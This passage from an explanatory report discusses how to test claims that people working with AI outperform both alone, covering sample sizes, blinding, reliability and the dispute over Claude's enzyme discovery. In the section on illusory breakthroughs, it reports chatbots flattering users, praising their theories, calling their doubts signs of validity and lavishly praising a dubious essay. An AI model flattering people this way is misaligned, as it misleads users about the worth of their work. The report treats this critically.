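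Riedl and Rosas treat this as strong evidence of synergy, but they use the word differently, to mean information about the right answer that is available only from the person and the AI together. A pair can have this synergy and still score lower than the AI alone. Suppose the AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a person working with it gets 10 of the other 20 right but makes 15 of the AI's correct answers wrong. The pair scores 75, five fewer than the AI alone, even though the person contributed something the AI lacked.

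People sometimes correct a mistake just by looking at a question again, so the study also needs a comparison group that takes a second look without AI. An AI that fails a question once may get it right on another attempt, so the testers should ask it several times before they call the question too hard for it.

Riedl and Rosas also discuss tasks that neither partner can attempt alone, such as the reporter's fraud investigation. They suggest forming teams at random and measuring the members' skills on other tasks. If some teams consistently do better than expected from their members' skills, something about working together is probably responsible.

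Recording individual answers also lets the testers check whether the AI and the reviewers misjudge the same treatments. If they do, the testers should expect little synergy, however good both are. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that whether a pair can beat both of its members depends on how their errors are related as well as on how accurate each member is. On several sets of real forecasting questions, current models did not meet the conditions the paper derives for such a gain, and prompts designed to make the models' errors differ from people's helped little.

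### Work out how many cases are needed

Even a good comparison can mislead if it is too small. Suppose pairs are right 85% of the time and the AI alone 80%. The number of independent cases needed in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 0.85 and 0.80, the formula gives

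*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.0025 ≈ 900.

A test with 100 cases in each group would usually miss the difference.

The cases also have to be independent. If the twelve reviews draw 75 conclusions each, that makes 900, but one careless search can spoil dozens of them. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between conclusions in the same review, the 900 carry about as much information as 107 independent ones. Adding more reviews would therefore help far more than making each review longer.

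Testers need fewer cases if they give the same ones to the human-AI pairs and to the AI alone, because the comparison then depends only on the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If those make up 10% of the total, about 310 independent cases are enough to detect the same five-point difference.

Confirming the institute claim takes less evidence for speed than for quality. A 17-fold saving in time is so large that a dozen pairs could confirm it. But "what an institute does" implies that the pairs' reviews are as good as the institute's, and finding no difference in a small study doesn't establish that. If the pairs and the institute are both right 85% of the time, showing that the pairs are at most five percentage points worse takes about 800 independent cases in each group.

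The laboratory trial shows how hard it is to choose a sample size. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of those with it to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. The tasks proved much harder, and so few people succeeded that the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result therefore makes the planned-for gain of about 22 percentage points very unlikely, but AI could still have doubled a beginner's small chance of success. A bigger pilot study might have revealed the problem in time.

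### Use new tasks and blind graders

An AI may have read the answer to an old question during training. For the reviews, the testers could therefore pick treatments for which a large trial has finished but the results have not been published. Neither the people nor the AI could look up those results, and the testers could check the reviews against them once they come out. Treatments with known effects are still useful for practice, because the testers can use them to give the pairs the feedback that Berger and colleagues found missing from most experiments.

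Graders should not know who wrote which review, because a grader who admires the institute may forgive its mistakes, and a grader who dislikes AI may look harder for errors. Blinding is difficult when AI prose has a recognisable style. The testers can put all the reviews into one format, then ask the graders to guess which ones involved AI. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

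Hiding which group each sample came from was easier in the laboratory. Participants labelled their samples with secret codes. Two coordinators who took no part in the grading collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone assessed them.

### Measure the finished result

After three weeks, the pair may have twelve drafts but no finished reviews. The time should be measured until every review is fit to publish, including checking and correction. If referees send back five of the twelve and correcting them takes another six weeks, the pair needed nine weeks and was about six times as fast as the institute.

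The pair's total should include the time other people spend checking their work. If experts spend 40 person-weeks on this, the total rises from six person-weeks to 46, and the apparent gain in productivity falls from 160-fold to about 21-fold. The institute's 960 person-weeks must also include its own referees' time. The testers should take these times from records, because people can badly misjudge their own speed, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

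### Repeat the test with other people

One successful pair shows that a person working with an AI can exceed human limits, but not whether people in general can. Choosing the best researchers for the next attempt may not be the way to find out, because Riedl and Weidmann found that the ability to solve problems with AI is distinct from the ability to solve them alone. They estimated each person's two abilities separately using *item response theory*, a statistical method that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together.

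People who were better at working out what others know and think did better when working with AI, but no better when working alone. The estimated benefit of AI was zero for someone who scored zero on this skill, though the margin of error was wide. People with low solo ability gained the most from AI, but those with high solo ability still had the best results overall. The two people who made the claim about the institute may therefore be ordinary researchers but exceptional users of AI. Testing a dozen randomly chosen pairs would show how much their claim depends on exceptional skill with AI.

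The choice of model also matters, but perhaps less than one would expect. In the same study, GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. These gains are relative to people working alone, so by themselves they show only augmentation.

### Test again later with the AI off

The testers should also have each person assess a few studies without AI at the start and again a year later. Otherwise they could miss a decline in unaided ability. The later test needs new studies of similar difficulty, since people may remember the old ones.

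### Find out whether the limit still binds

Suppose the claim passes every test so far. The pairs finish twelve sound reviews in three weeks and do better than both people alone and the AI alone. This is synergy, but the hours people need to read and weigh studies may still limit the pairs. The testers can check this by giving half of the pairs six weeks. If those pairs write better reviews, or more of them, time still limits the pairs.

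For other limits, testers can look for the point where people without AI stop improving. Proponents say that large groups lose focus and need managers, and that AI changes this. The invented figures below show two ways AI might raise the output of groups without managers.

| People in the group | Sound reviews without AI | With AI, if the limit remains | With AI, if the limit moves |
|---|---|---|---|
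| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 16 | 3 | 12 | 30 |
| 32 | 3 | 12 | 58 |

Without AI, groups stop improving at eight people. In the third column, AI multiplies their output by four, and every group shows synergy if the AI alone could write only two sound reviews. But these groups still stop improving at eight people, so AI hasn't removed whatever held back large groups. Output keeps rising beyond eight people only in the last column.

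A test on groups of two would give the same result in both cases, four reviews instead of one. Even the last column shows only that the limit no longer applies to groups of up to 32. It might return in groups of 200, where nobody can keep up with what the others are doing.

### What a gain in accuracy is evidence of

A doctor who uses a medical review has usually taken no part in testing it, but she wants to know whether to believe it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, ask how much she should be reassured if the people and the AI who wrote the review have outperformed both people alone and AI alone in the past. They call this complementarity, which is what synergy means in this report.

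Their answer builds on Goldman's reliabilism and judges the process of the person and the AI working together in a particular way. Past synergy is evidence that this process is reliable, but doesn't make it reliable. If the person is right 30% of the time, the AI 35% and the pair 40%, the pair shows synergy but is still wrong more often than right. If the AI is always right, no pair can beat it, so synergy is impossible, but a person who always follows the AI is perfectly reliable.

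An average can also hide failures. The pairs might do better than the AI on heart drugs but worse on cancer drugs, which would matter to a doctor who treats cancer. Ferrario and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for relevant subgroups, along with how stable the gain is, how well people are trained and who watches for errors. Stability is a particular problem with AI because companies often replace their models, and even a careful year-long test of one model may be poor evidence of how the next one will perform.

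Ferrario and colleagues also propose subtracting the cost of a gain:

net gain = gain − *λ* × cost.

Here *λ* (lambda) is the smallest improvement that an institution requires for each extra unit of time or other resources. Suppose the better of the person and the AI is wrong on 10% of cases when working alone and the pair is wrong on 8%, a gain of two percentage points, but working together adds five minutes to each case. A hospital that requires 0.5 points for each extra minute would count a net loss of 0.5 points, while one that requires 0.3 points would count a net gain of 0.5 points.

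One example is a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings using software. She and the software nearly always agree, so working together adds little accuracy, but every extra round of checking delays court hearings. The lab can be reliable without much synergy because its methods are validated and colleagues check the work.

The formula is useful because it requires people to state what they think extra accuracy is worth. But it doesn't determine *λ*, and someone who chooses *λ* after seeing the results can make almost any gain look worthwhile. So *λ*, like the outcome, should be fixed in advance.

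### Breakthroughs that aren't real

Most claims never get a test like this. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a LessWrong post, describes people who wrongly believe they have made a major discovery with a chatbot. Typically, the chatbot has told them over a long conversation that the discovery is important, and they have never published peer-reviewed research in the field. The theory often combines several fields and uses newly invented terms. The chatbot may also have told them that their doubts are a sign that the idea is valid.

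The post recommends three checks, starting with the easiest.

1. Give the theory to a different model with its memory switched off, without saying whose theory it is. Decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and don't take the criticism back to the first chatbot, which may explain it away.
2. State a specific hypothesis that makes numerical predictions, design an experiment that would expose it if it were false, register the prediction publicly and run the experiment.
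3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, publish the data with it, and ask other people for criticism.

Several readers objected to these checks. One pointed out that much science, such as building an instrument or finding a simpler theory with the same predictions as the old one, involves no experiment or numerical hypothesis. He thought it was more important to know the current state of the field. The post's writer agreed with most of this but kept the strict checks, because people fooled by a chatbot would assume that their own theory was an exception. The strict checks are reasonable for a warning, though they would be a poor definition of science.

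Another reader argued that a result can be correct and new and still interest nobody. The reader also suggested asking a model to search for earlier work instead of asking it whether an idea is new, because models are too likely to answer yes, and a search that finds nothing is better evidence that the idea is new.

A third reader tried the first check on a deliberately dubious essay they had written, which argued that ageing extends life. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1's assessment was closest to the reader's own. Flattery is a serious weakness in a check that relies on a model's judgement, though newer models may flatter less.

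Even a fairly good model would approve many false theories if real breakthroughs are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 claimed breakthroughs are real, and the model approves 90% of the real ones and 20% of the others. It would approve nine real breakthroughs and 198 false ones, so a claim that passed would have only about a 4% chance of being real. The check is much better at ruling theories out, since only one of the 793 it rejected would be real. Passing is therefore only a reason to go on to the second check.

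The two people in the worked claim face the same danger. After three weeks with one model, they may well ask it whether their reviews are as good as the institute's, and its answer would be very weak evidence.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

A real finding can also be poor evidence about a combined system if nobody knows who contributed what. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. Near one of these genes, an agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA that resembled part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.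 Anthropic said its scientists' only contributions were the initial instructions and the laboratory experiments.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had shared key ones with Claude, which they had used regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic might have trained later models on this material, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

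Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. It adds that Anthropic credited earlier research with identifying the enzyme itself, and claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had found that pattern more than a year earlier.

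Mestre could be right that his group was first even if Claude found the system independently. He would then deserve credit for the earlier discovery, but the 21-hour search would still be good evidence of what the agents can do. If Claude had learned of the system from his group, the 21 hours would leave out years of human work, and the search would be closer to looking something up.

The claim about speed also lacks a measured comparison. Anthropic said that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The company's estimate is plausible, but no team of biologists searched the same database with ordinary software and an equal budget. The work is also unfinished, because nobody has yet established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes, and other scientists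 have not formally reviewed the work.

Anthropic could publish the agents' instructions and logs, which would show how the agents noticed the pattern but not everything the model had learned in training. It could also repeat the search with a model that it finished training before Mestre's group made its discovery. If that model found the pattern, the group's conversations with Claude could not have been the reason. A failure would not settle the dispute, because the older model might be less capable.
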